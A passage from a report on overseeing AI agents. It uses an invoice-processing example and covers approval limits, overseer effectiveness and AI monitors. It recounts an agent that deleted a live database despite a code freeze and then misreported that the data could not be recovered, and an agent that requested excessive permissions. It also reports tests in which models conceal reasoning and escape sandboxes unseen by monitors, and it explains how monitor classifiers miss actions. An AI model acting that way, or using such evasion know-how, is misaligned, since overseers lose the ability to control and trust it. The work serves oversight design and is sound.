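| Pay a larger matched invoice | Rarely | Over £10,000 | Low | Manager | Approval covers one invoice and expires that evening |
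| Offer a supplier a settlement | With difficulty | Up to £500 | Medium | Agent, within a plan the clerk has approved | The supplier proposes different terms |
| Pay into a new or changed account | Rarely | Any | High | Manager, after the clerk telephones the supplier | The details change again |
| Give part of a task to another agent | Depends on the task | Any | High | Manager | The task ends; the second agent can't pass it on |
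| Add a supplier, or change these limits | Yes, but payments made in the meantime may be lost | Any | High | People outside the finance team | The agent never has this authority |

The monthly total in the second row closes the loophole in the old £10,000 rule by counting the parts of a split bill together. The last row covers actions that look harmless because they are reversible, but that can lead to payments nobody can recover.

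IMDA's text allows the second row, though not quite consistently. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that should require approval, but elsewhere gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The looser reading is more practical. If people review only 30 of a day's 400 invoices, they can give each one five minutes and finish in two and a half hours. Giving all 400 one minute each would take six hours and forty minutes.

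The saving depends on sorting the invoices correctly. The payment system should sort them using facts such as the amount and the age of the account. If the agent described its own actions as routine or reversible, it would in effect be deciding who oversees it. The company should also check a random sample of the 370 invoices that no person sees beforehand, because nothing else would reveal a kind of error that the table doesn't anticipate.

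### Levels of autonomy and a fixed ceiling

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a general five-level scale, with each level named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences when the agent asks. An approver acts only on blocked or consequential steps, and an observer can watch the agent and stop it in an emergency. IMDA cites this scale and uses a similar one with four levels.

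The proposal's most useful claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, so a company can give a very capable agent very little autonomy. Feng and colleagues also suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Buyers could check these certificates, but one level per agent is too coarse for the finance team, whose agent works under an observer when it matches invoices and under an approver when it pays large ones. Levels work better when they are assigned to kinds of action, as Dayos's are.

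A scale of autonomy leaves open how much autonomy to allow. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) calls for a fixed limit below the top of the scale. The paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set. It argues that the risks to people grow as they give up control, because each decision passed to the system is another place where an error can go uncorrected. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

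A ceiling on the agent's authority also protects against the tendency to loosen rules and never tighten them, because nobody has to argue against each new extension.

But growing risk doesn't by itself show that full autonomy is worse than the alternative. People make errors too, and where a person is slow or unavailable, keeping one in control may do more harm than good. The missile example supports independent checks at least as strongly as it supports human control, because comparing systems exposed the error. The argument against full autonomy is strongest for decisions where a single mistake could be catastrophic, which are rare in invoice processing.

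A more practical objection is that approvals become a bottleneck, so people bypass them, as in the many coding sessions that start with permission prompts switched off. The bottleneck gets worse as the agent's workload grows. If 30 invoices a day each need five minutes of a person's time, a tenfold increase with the same mix would mean 300 invoices and 25 hours of review a day. The company would have to hire about three more people, and it would be under strong pressure to shorten the list of actions that need approval.

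This objection counts against long lists of approvals more than against prohibitions. A rule that the agent may never edit the supplier list creates no approval requests, but it does create work for the people who maintain the list. If they are too slow, somebody may lend the agent a password, so any ceiling needs enough staff to support it. The company could also stop the agent from taking on new invoices while more than a day's cases are waiting for a person. This would slow the agent down before the backlog weakened the checks.

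### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. By Lemkin's public account, the agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

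Approving each command might have saved the database, but only if Lemkin had recognised the dangerous one among many others. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a visibly dangerous command. Approving a plan would probably not have helped, because an approved plan limits an agent only if something outside the agent enforces it. The freeze was already a clear plan, and the agent departed from it.

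If the platform had enforced a checkpoint on destructive changes to live data, Lemkin would have had one request to consider before any such change. A prohibition would have been more reliable, and Replit chose that remedy. Masad announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on new code could not reach customers' data. He also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

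The agent wrongly believed that no one could undo its action, which made the damage look worse than it was. An agent that wrongly believed a deletion was reversible might have gone ahead without asking. For this reason, the payment system, not the agent, should sort the finance team's invoices.

One incident can't establish how often each limit works, because people hear about the instructions that fail and not the freezes that agents respect. The incident does show that a clear instruction from the responsible person isn't enough, and that a backup can save a company when every other limit has failed.

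### How each limit holds up as agents improve

The four questions for any safeguard give different answers for the four limits:

| Limit | What does it rely on? | Does that weaken as the AI improves? | Would anyone notice? | What happens when it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A person who reads and understands every request | Yes, as requests multiply and sound more convincing | Only with planted errors | The action goes ahead with a person's approval on record |
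| Approval of a plan | A complete plan, and an agent that keeps to it | Partly: longer tasks leave more for the agent to decide later | If someone compares the log with the plan | The agent acts outside a plan that everyone thinks is in force |
| Checkpoints at set events | The right list of events, and a system that recognises them | Partly: a more inventive agent finds routes that avoid the list | If someone samples the cases that passed | A serious action passes as routine |
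| Prohibition enforced outside the agent | A barrier that the agent can't change or get round | Little, until it can break the barrier or persuade someone to open it | Blocked attempts leave a record, but a successful way round may not | Possibly severe harm, because nobody was watching for it |

Approving each action is the worst of the four ways of dividing authority, because it depends mainly on human attention, and a more capable agent uses up more of it. It still suits rare, important decisions and a new agent's first weeks, when the manager is learning how the agent behaves. Plan approval is the only one of the four that regularly reveals differences in priorities, such as the manager's preference for fraud prevention over speed, so it is worth keeping even though it is weak as a barrier.

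Prohibitions hold up best against dangers that somebody foresaw, as long as the wrong people can't lift them. The staff slowed down by a limit have the strongest reason to remove it, so the right to change the finance agent's limits should belong to someone outside the finance team. A useful rule of thumb from IMDA is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to grant a role with full control of the account. The automated check caught the mismatch. If the agent had been working with the permissions of someone who couldn't grant that role, the attempt would have failed even if the check had missed it.

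## Keeping human overseers competent and independent

People still make some decisions, however a company limits its agent. In the finance team, the manager approves every payment into a changed account, and people outside the team maintain the list of suppliers. Their decisions protect the company only if they can recognise a bad payment and are free to stop it.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

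Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, which she lacks if her only control is a broken stop button. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. People can lose it through exhaustion, or because a job such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests.

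Suppose the printer's invoice with the new account number reaches the finance manager. The number makes her suspect fraud, she has a working "hold" button, and she is rested and alert. But her bonus depends on how many invoices the company pays within five days, and holding this one would take her below the target, so she approves it. She lacks only fitting intentions. A different bonus might have helped, but a fraud course or a clearer screen wouldn't have. Now suppose she has no such bonus and presses "hold" at once, but the payment system has already sent the money. She then lacks only causal power, and the company would need to change its payment schedule.

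According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. The manager who approved the invoice to protect her bonus is therefore responsible for the loss, even though she was an ineffective overseer. The manager who pressed "hold" too late to make a difference is not responsible for it.

In this conceptual analysis, Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because the answer varies with the task. A company can use the conditions to identify what an overseer lacks, but it needs other evidence, such as whether she catches planted errors, to tell whether she has enough knowledge and power. A more capable agent also strains some conditions more than others. It may act before she can stop it, explain its mistakes more convincingly, and make so few of them that her attention drifts. Her intentions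 depend much more on her employer than on the agent.

### Blame without control

An overseer may be blamed for harm she had no means to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person closest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the organisations that built or chose the system.

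*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a case in Detroit where police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, and the chief said that facial recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although its leaders had chosen to use the system and the chief had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time.

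As Green accepts, the officers could have investigated more thoroughly before making an arrest. They had some control over the arrest but none over the decision to buy the system. A fair inquiry would have examined both decisions.

A finance manager who approves 400 invoices a day is in a similar position. Each approval leaves a record with her name on it, but the record doesn't show that she had one minute to decide. If a false invoice gets through, she will look more responsible than the person who set her workload.

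People may sense when they lack control. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than those with one. But an employer may still blame an overseer who felt she had no control. A company can reduce this danger by writing down, before it assigns the role, what the overseer can see and stop and how much time she has.

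### Green's argument for testing oversight first

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument against relying on such policies runs as follows:

1. The policies let governments use algorithms in high-stakes decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
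2. People often can't perform this oversight.
3. Oversight that doesn't work still makes a flawed system look acceptable, and it shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who use it.
4. Institutions should therefore have to justify a system, and show that people can oversee it, before they use it.

For the second premise, Green cites a study of police in London, who judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several parts of the United States overruled risk scores, they frequently did so to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. Explanations led some people to trust wrong advice more. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human involvement improved results on tasks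 that people did better than the AI. The evidence therefore supports the claim that human oversight often fails, but not that it always fails.

The third premise rests on examples. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics raised concerns. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees this reasoning as contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and if it can change one, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's worries about errors and bias. These cases show how officials can use human oversight to defend a system, but not how many would have rejected the system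 if they couldn't promise oversight.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, considering whether any use of it would be unacceptable, how much individual discretion the decision requires, and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The agency would also have to provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. Developers would run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, and then experiments with the professionals who would use the system. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could refuse permission. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, city departments already need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

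A private company can use most of this approach, even though it has no electorate. Before the agent pays its first invoice, the finance department could test whether the manager catches false invoices when she has the agent's notes, and submit the results to someone it doesn't control, such as the board's audit committee.

### Objections to the argument

Better training and tools may help overseers, though Green treats this as an open empirical question. In some experiments, people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice. He doubts that such measures will be enough, because training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and because governments usually adopt algorithms that predict better than the people who have to check them. He adds that even perfect oversight would make unjust systems harder to oppose. That concern matters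 for mass surveillance but less for paying invoices, since few people object to the task itself. For the finance team, the main question is therefore whether training works, which is a reason to test it.

Testing requires an agreed right answer. Whether an invoice comes from a fraudster is a matter of fact, but people disagree about whether a benefits officer has treated a family fairly, so a catch rate of 80% for "unfair decisions" could look more precise than it is. Tests can also go out of date. An agency may spend six months testing its staff with a prediction tool and then use the tool for years, but a developer may update an agent several times during a test of that length. Green calls for monitoring after adoption, and for agents this may matter more than the initial experiment.

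Institutions also have their own motives, such as showing that an expensive purchase works. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, through elections, limited terms, courts and the division of powers. Legal scholars have since applied this idea of institutionalised distrust to AI oversight. They assume that some overseers will be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and ask for justified decisions, shared decisions, rotating auditors and a right of appeal. These measures complement Green's proposal because they address oversight that passed its test and then deteriorated.

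Safeguards based on distrust of overseers can also weaken oversight. An auditor who moves on after two years has less time to become friendly with the people she audits, but also less time to learn how their systems work. Adding reviewers can even let more errors through. If two managers each catch 80% of false invoices and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, less than the 80% one careful manager would catch alone. Gaube and colleagues found this kind of risk when they applied their framework to hiring, where responsibility was spread across two formally designated overseers. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second and count each person's misses separately.

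### What each layer of oversight can see

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. One of their examples is an AI tool that flags suspected bleeding on head CT scans and moves urgent cases up the radiologists' worklist.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they are best placed to see | What they can do | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | This patient's scan and medical situation | Override the tool, correct the report, alert the stroke team | They follow the tool under time pressure, or tire of false alarms |
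| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Patterns across many patients, such as more errors in one group | Restrict or suspend the tool, have it retrained | They notice late, or averages hide serious errors |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies | Breaches of rules and contracts, legal claims, reports of harm | Require retraining, impose sanctions, withdraw certification | Reports arrive late, or the rules are too general for the clinic |

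Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner, and the tool begins to miss more bleeds on its images. Ten radiologists each notice one extra miss that month. Each can correct the report and protect the patient, but one miss looks like bad luck. The systemic team compares the new scanner with the old one and sees ten extra misses on the new one. The team's dashboard won't show that a patient's scan looks odd because of an old operation, which the radiologist knows from the medical history. A compliance officer may be the only person who checks whether the tool's approval covers the new scanner.

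The three layers depend on one another. If the systemic team measures errors by counting radiologists' corrections, its figures are as ambiguous as any override rate and will look better when radiologists stop checking. The team therefore needs its own evidence, for example from a random sample of scans that a senior radiologist reads without seeing the tool's output.

### Practice without the AI

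Overseers who stop doing the work may lose the skill to judge it. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox recommends that employers require structured practice without the AI rather than leave it to individual good intentions. It compares this practice to that of pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot. The US aviation regulator has advised airlines since 2013 to promote manual flying when conditions are suitable.

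The comparison with pilots is helpful but incomplete, because a pilot who flies badly by hand usually finds out within seconds, while a manager often gets no such feedback. Her practice therefore needs cases with known answers, or a colleague who checks the results against suppliers' records. It should also include rare and difficult cases, since twenty routine invoices would teach her little.

For example, she could handle 20 selected invoices a week without the agent. At five minutes each, this would take an hour and forty minutes, and the results would also show whether her unaided skill is declining. No direct evidence shows that such a schedule makes people better at overseeing AI agents. The Polish colonoscopy study gives slight reason to doubt it, because the doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did many examinations without AI.

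This practice becomes harder to defend as the agent improves, though no harder to organise. An hour and forty minutes of slow manual work looks more wasteful with each improvement, so managers under cost pressure are likely to cut it. Practice also can't preserve manual skill at tasks that no person could do unaided, such as comparing every contract the company has ever signed. For those tasks, the company can preserve only the skill of checking samples of the agent's results.

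### Workload, rotation and permission to stop

Sterz and colleagues list time pressure and exhaustion among the things that undermine oversight. In Anthropic's seeded-error test, people also blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, though fatigue may not be the reason.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or on places where they understood the AI's weaknesses. The four workshops collected experiences and ideas for better interfaces, and did not compare how many errors people caught under different workloads. The findings support limiting workload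 to make the job bearable, but a company has to run its own tests to learn how many invoices a manager can review well.

Rotating overseers could relieve boredom and return them to ordinary work before their skills fade. It might also keep a manager from gradually adopting the agent's priorities. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. A newcomer also lacks local knowledge, for example that the printer always sends two invoices in December, so the outgoing overseer should stay for a few weeks.

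Overseers also need to be able to stop the work without suffering for it. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a bad output through because they fear they can't explain their decision well enough. Some organisations require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. This may prevent careless overrides, but it makes agreeing with the AI the easier choice. For high-risk decisions, a company could instead ask for a short reason whether the overseer accepts or overrides the AI's output.

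It should also expect most stops to be mistaken. In the printer example, holding a genuine invoice costs the company a discount of £368, and paying a false one costs it £18,032. Holding is worthwhile if

*p* × £18,032 > (1 − *p*) × £368,

where *p* is the probability of fraud. This is true whenever *p* is above 2%. At that threshold, the manager would be wrong 49 times out of 50 and the company would still break even, leaving aside the time spent and the suppliers' irritation. An employer who criticises her after three false alarms is teaching her to let frauds through.

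Many industrial employers allow any worker to stop a job that looks unsafe, and US aviation offers limited immunity to people who report problems. The case for applying these practices to AI oversight rests on analogy, but doing so seems a low-effort precaution, as long as the company also counts false alarms and finds out why they happen.

### Challenge from outside the team

The manager may be competent and still be too close to the work to question it. US banking regulators addressed this problem in 2011 with guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risks of the models that banks use to make decisions. One of its principles was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on their incentives, competence and influence, which closely match three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions: fitting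 intentions, epistemic access and causal power. According to the compliance blog RiskTemplate (2026), insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies modelled their own rules on the guidance.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance in April 2026 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that the new version covers some AI models but explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. It also sets no enforceable standards, according to the regulator's statement quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices, and KPMG (2026) notes that the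 regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI. For now, the guidance doesn't require effective challenge for a bank's invoice agent.

The finance team's company could still adopt the principle. A risk officer from outside the finance department would examine the agent before launch and after major changes, and could delay its use. She would ask, for instance, what the agent does when a discount conflicts with a fraud check, and would test such cases herself. Her pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the finance director or on how quickly the company introduces the agent.

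Internal auditors check whether the risk officer did her tests, whether she had the records she needed, and what happened to her objections. They don't need to repeat all of the tests themselves. They should report to the board's audit committee, because the finance director might not welcome their findings. Suppose the risk officer raised 12 serious objections in a year and the company changed nothing. All 12 may have been mistaken, but the auditors should find out whether she had any influence. If she raised none, the agent may be sound, or she may not know what to look for. The auditors could test this by giving her an agent configuration with a known flaw.

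Fifteen years of bank guidance show that large organisations can set up this kind of challenge, but not how many losses it prevented. The models involved were also often much easier to specify than an agent that chooses its own steps.

### When the makers know more than the challengers

An independent challenger has better motives, but she may still lack the knowledge she needs. The World Economic Forum article points out that the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. A company's risk officer may likewise depend on the agent's developer to explain how the agent works. By Sterz and colleagues' standard, even an independent officer is ineffective if she can't recognise a bad explanation.

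How much this matters depends on what she has to find out. She doesn't need to understand the model to compare payments with suppliers' own records, check that the payment system rejects an unlisted account, or plant false invoices and see who catches them. She could still do all of this if the next agent were much harder to understand. But she may be unable to judge whether the developer's tests resemble the company's work, or whether an update has changed how the agent weighs speed against fraud prevention in cases she hasn't tried. She would then have to rely on evidence that the developer selected.

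The risk officer could refuse to approve the agent until the developer provides better evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows more, but if she can't tell good evidence from bad, she will either reject sound systems or eventually be persuaded by a confident presentation. Hiring someone who used to work for the developer would bring in the missing knowledge, but a person who hopes to return there may be reluctant to embarrass the company. It may be better for technical specialists, including the developer's, to answer questions and run tests that the risk officer chooses, while she makes the decision.

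AI developers also have gaps in their knowledge. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the EU's AI Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A developer may know an agent's error rate precisely without knowing that the finance manager who approves invoices gets a bonus for fast payment and answers the phone while she approves them. A risk officer could learn this by watching her work for an afternoon.

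## Using AI to monitor AI teammates

A finance manager who checks 30 of a day's 400 invoices, at five minutes each, never sees the emails, searches and database queries behind the other 370, and more training won't change that. Companies therefore give part of the checking to an AI monitor, which reviews another AI's actions or reasoning and can flag or block them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes it as typical for one leading AI agent to monitor another.

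Agents can also work too fast for people to follow. Inc. Russia describes an incident in which about 12,000 AI agents coordinated faster than anyone could track. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of three auditors who investigated it, said there was too much data to work out what had happened without AI.

Some monitors review an agent's actions only after they happen. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses a model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week from a similar system. A half-hour delay may be harmless when the agent has written a draft, but it may be too long to recover money the agent has paid to a fraudster.

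### What a monitor can read

A monitor can draw on four kinds of evidence, which AISI calls oversight surfaces. In the case of the printer's invoice with the new account number, they might look like this:

| Evidence | What a monitor might find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent emailed the address on the invoice, then scheduled a payment to a new account | A harmful action can look like an ordinary one |
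| Written reasoning | "The discount expires today, so an email will have to do" | The text may leave out what influenced the decision |
| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works | A pattern that accompanied deception in earlier tests | The methods are immature and require access to the model's internals |
| Messages between agents | The payment agent tells the reconciliation agent that the account is confirmed | Future agents may not communicate in readable text |

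Experts disagree about which kind of evidence to trust. Zack Korman, who runs a monitoring company, told Inc. Russia that a model's written reasoning is the most reliable sign of trouble. The technology blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis to AI monitors, because a malicious model might suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it. Goodfire, which sells activation-based monitors, relies on the idea that a model's internal signals are harder to fake than its behaviour.

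For the finance team, the agent's actions are the natural place to start monitoring. A payment to an account that isn't on the supplier list is suspicious whatever the agent wrote about it. But if the agent ranks discounts above fraud checks, an action log won't show this until the two conflict, while the agent's written reasoning might show it earlier.

### How the approval check in Claude Code works

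A classifier model monitors Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by sorting its proposed actions into allowed and blocked before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the classifier works.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. Edits inside the user's own project also go ahead without review, and the user can inspect and reverse them. The classifier reviews most other actions, including running commands on the computer, making web requests and launching more agents.

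The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. When Anthropic tried including this material, the classifier became worse at spotting overreach. Without it, though, the classifier has less information about where the agent got its information. A similar check on the finance agent would receive the manager's instruction and the proposed payment, but not the note "Price increase agreed under the framework contract".

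The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions clear this stage and go ahead without further review. If the classifier flags an action, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns control to a person, or ends the session if the agent is running unattended.

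The classifier also checks work that the agent delegates. A second agent would otherwise treat the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user. The classifier compares the task with the user's request before the second agent starts, and reviews that agent's actions before it returns its results.

### What the check catches and what it misses

Anthropic tested the classifier in March 2026 on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside:

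| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If the same rates applied to the finance agent's 20,000 payments a month, of which 40 are harmful, the first stage alone would block about 1,700 good payments and miss three bad ones. Adding the second stage would reduce the good payments blocked to 80 but increase the bad ones missed to seven. The two stages together would still catch 83% of bad payments, above the 75% that the company needed to keep its missed harm from growing. These rates come from coding commands, though, and may differ for payments, so the company would have to measure its own.

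The 17% miss rate is also uncertain. It represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed. The miss rate was much lower on artificial leaks, so testing a monitor only on invented cases could understate how often it misses real ones.

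In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Suppose the manager tells the finance agent to "sort out the overcharge with the printer", and the agent is about to accept £1,000 in return for dropping all other claims. A monitor can recognise that the agent would be giving up those claims for good. It is much harder to tell from the manager's message whether she meant to allow that, and a more capable monitor would still have the same short message to work from. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

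In August, Anthropic compared the automated check with manual approval in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was lower with the automated check at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

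This is better evidence than a laboratory test in one respect, because the people were doing their own work. But nobody assigned them to a mode, so users who kept manual approval may have had riskier tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions out of 100,000, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions under manual approval and 2,625 under the automated check. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common. The comparison therefore suggests that the check does at least as well as a typical user, but not that it more than halves the harm. Anthropic's seeded-error test with 1,053 paid testers also supports the first conclusion.

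Apollo Research, a British safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks and helped Anthropic strengthen it. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the revised check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. An improved monitor can therefore miss attacks that its predecessor caught, so a company that installs one should repeat its old tests as well as run new ones.

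### Foundations that may not last

How well a monitor works depends on the agent it watches. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A company that switches to a less monitorable agent could lose protection even if it keeps the same monitor.

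In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several leading AI companies recommended reading models' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write as they work, but cautioned that its usefulness might be fragile. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities. It concluded more broadly that current oversight depends on properties of today's AI systems that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. For example, models reason in readable text, store memories as text and have a limited ability to recognise and exploit tests. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Because developers don't routinely measure many of these properties, some of the loss could go unnoticed.

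This was a forecast based largely on expert judgement, not a claim that oversight was already broken. Taylor, giving a personal view, called today's oversight "pretty decent" and thought people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do something bad.

The experts also disagreed about whether developers will move to models that reason entirely in their internal state, which would leave monitors with no written reasoning to check. They differed on how much can be learned from honeypots, which are controlled scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave before its release. If a model recognises the scenario as a test, its good behaviour there reveals little. They also differed on whether a model trained to be honest about its reasoning will stay honest in real use.

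The most important disagreement for the finance team is whether monitoring actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones is enough. If it is, a company can protect itself without knowing much about the agent's aims; otherwise, someone needs strong evidence before launch that those aims are sound. The case that this is enough is stronger in payments than in many other fields, because each payment is a distinct event that another system can check against independent records. An agent that writes research code, by contrast, could do harm through a choice that no single action reveals.

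In December 2026, AISI published measurements from its tests of new models. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

AISI first measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working, rating difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. The best earlier model solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't check steps the model never writes down.

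Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to. OpenAI found a similar change in its own tests, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter its written reasoning 1.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. These tests measure an ability, and AISI's report gives no figure for how often models use it in ordinary work. Models also still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words.

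AISI then had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the results don't measure what customers' agents do. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, scored 32%, so the increase is not steady, but AISI sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. It still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long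 reasoning to carry out.

A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less often, but if the monitor relied on written reasoning, some of the drop may have occurred because there was less reasoning to read. A falling override rate is ambiguous in the same way.

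### When the monitor shares the agent's blind spots

Suppose the finance agent misreads a contract clause about returned goods and pays for paper that the company sent back. If the monitor runs on the same model, it may misread the clause the same way and approve the payment. This is correlated failure, in which the monitor tends to fail on the same cases as the agent, or two monitors tend to fail on the same cases.

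Correlation greatly reduces the value of a second check. If two monitors each miss a share *m* of harmful payments, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*),

where *φ* is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20% and their misses are independent (*φ* = 0), only 4% get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 12%, and with identical blind spots (*φ* = 1) it is 20%, so the second monitor adds nothing. Out of 40 harmful payments a month, the company would miss about two, five or eight.

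Using related models is only one cause. Oxford and SaferAI researchers, in an analysis covered by Help Net Security, point out that coding agents usually submit their work with their own explanation of it, and reviewers tend to accept the stated intention. Over months, agents also write many of the tests and documents that people use to judge later work, so an agent's blind spots can become part of the standard for checking it. The finance team would have this problem if it let the agent write the rules for matching invoices to orders and then used those rules to audit the agent.

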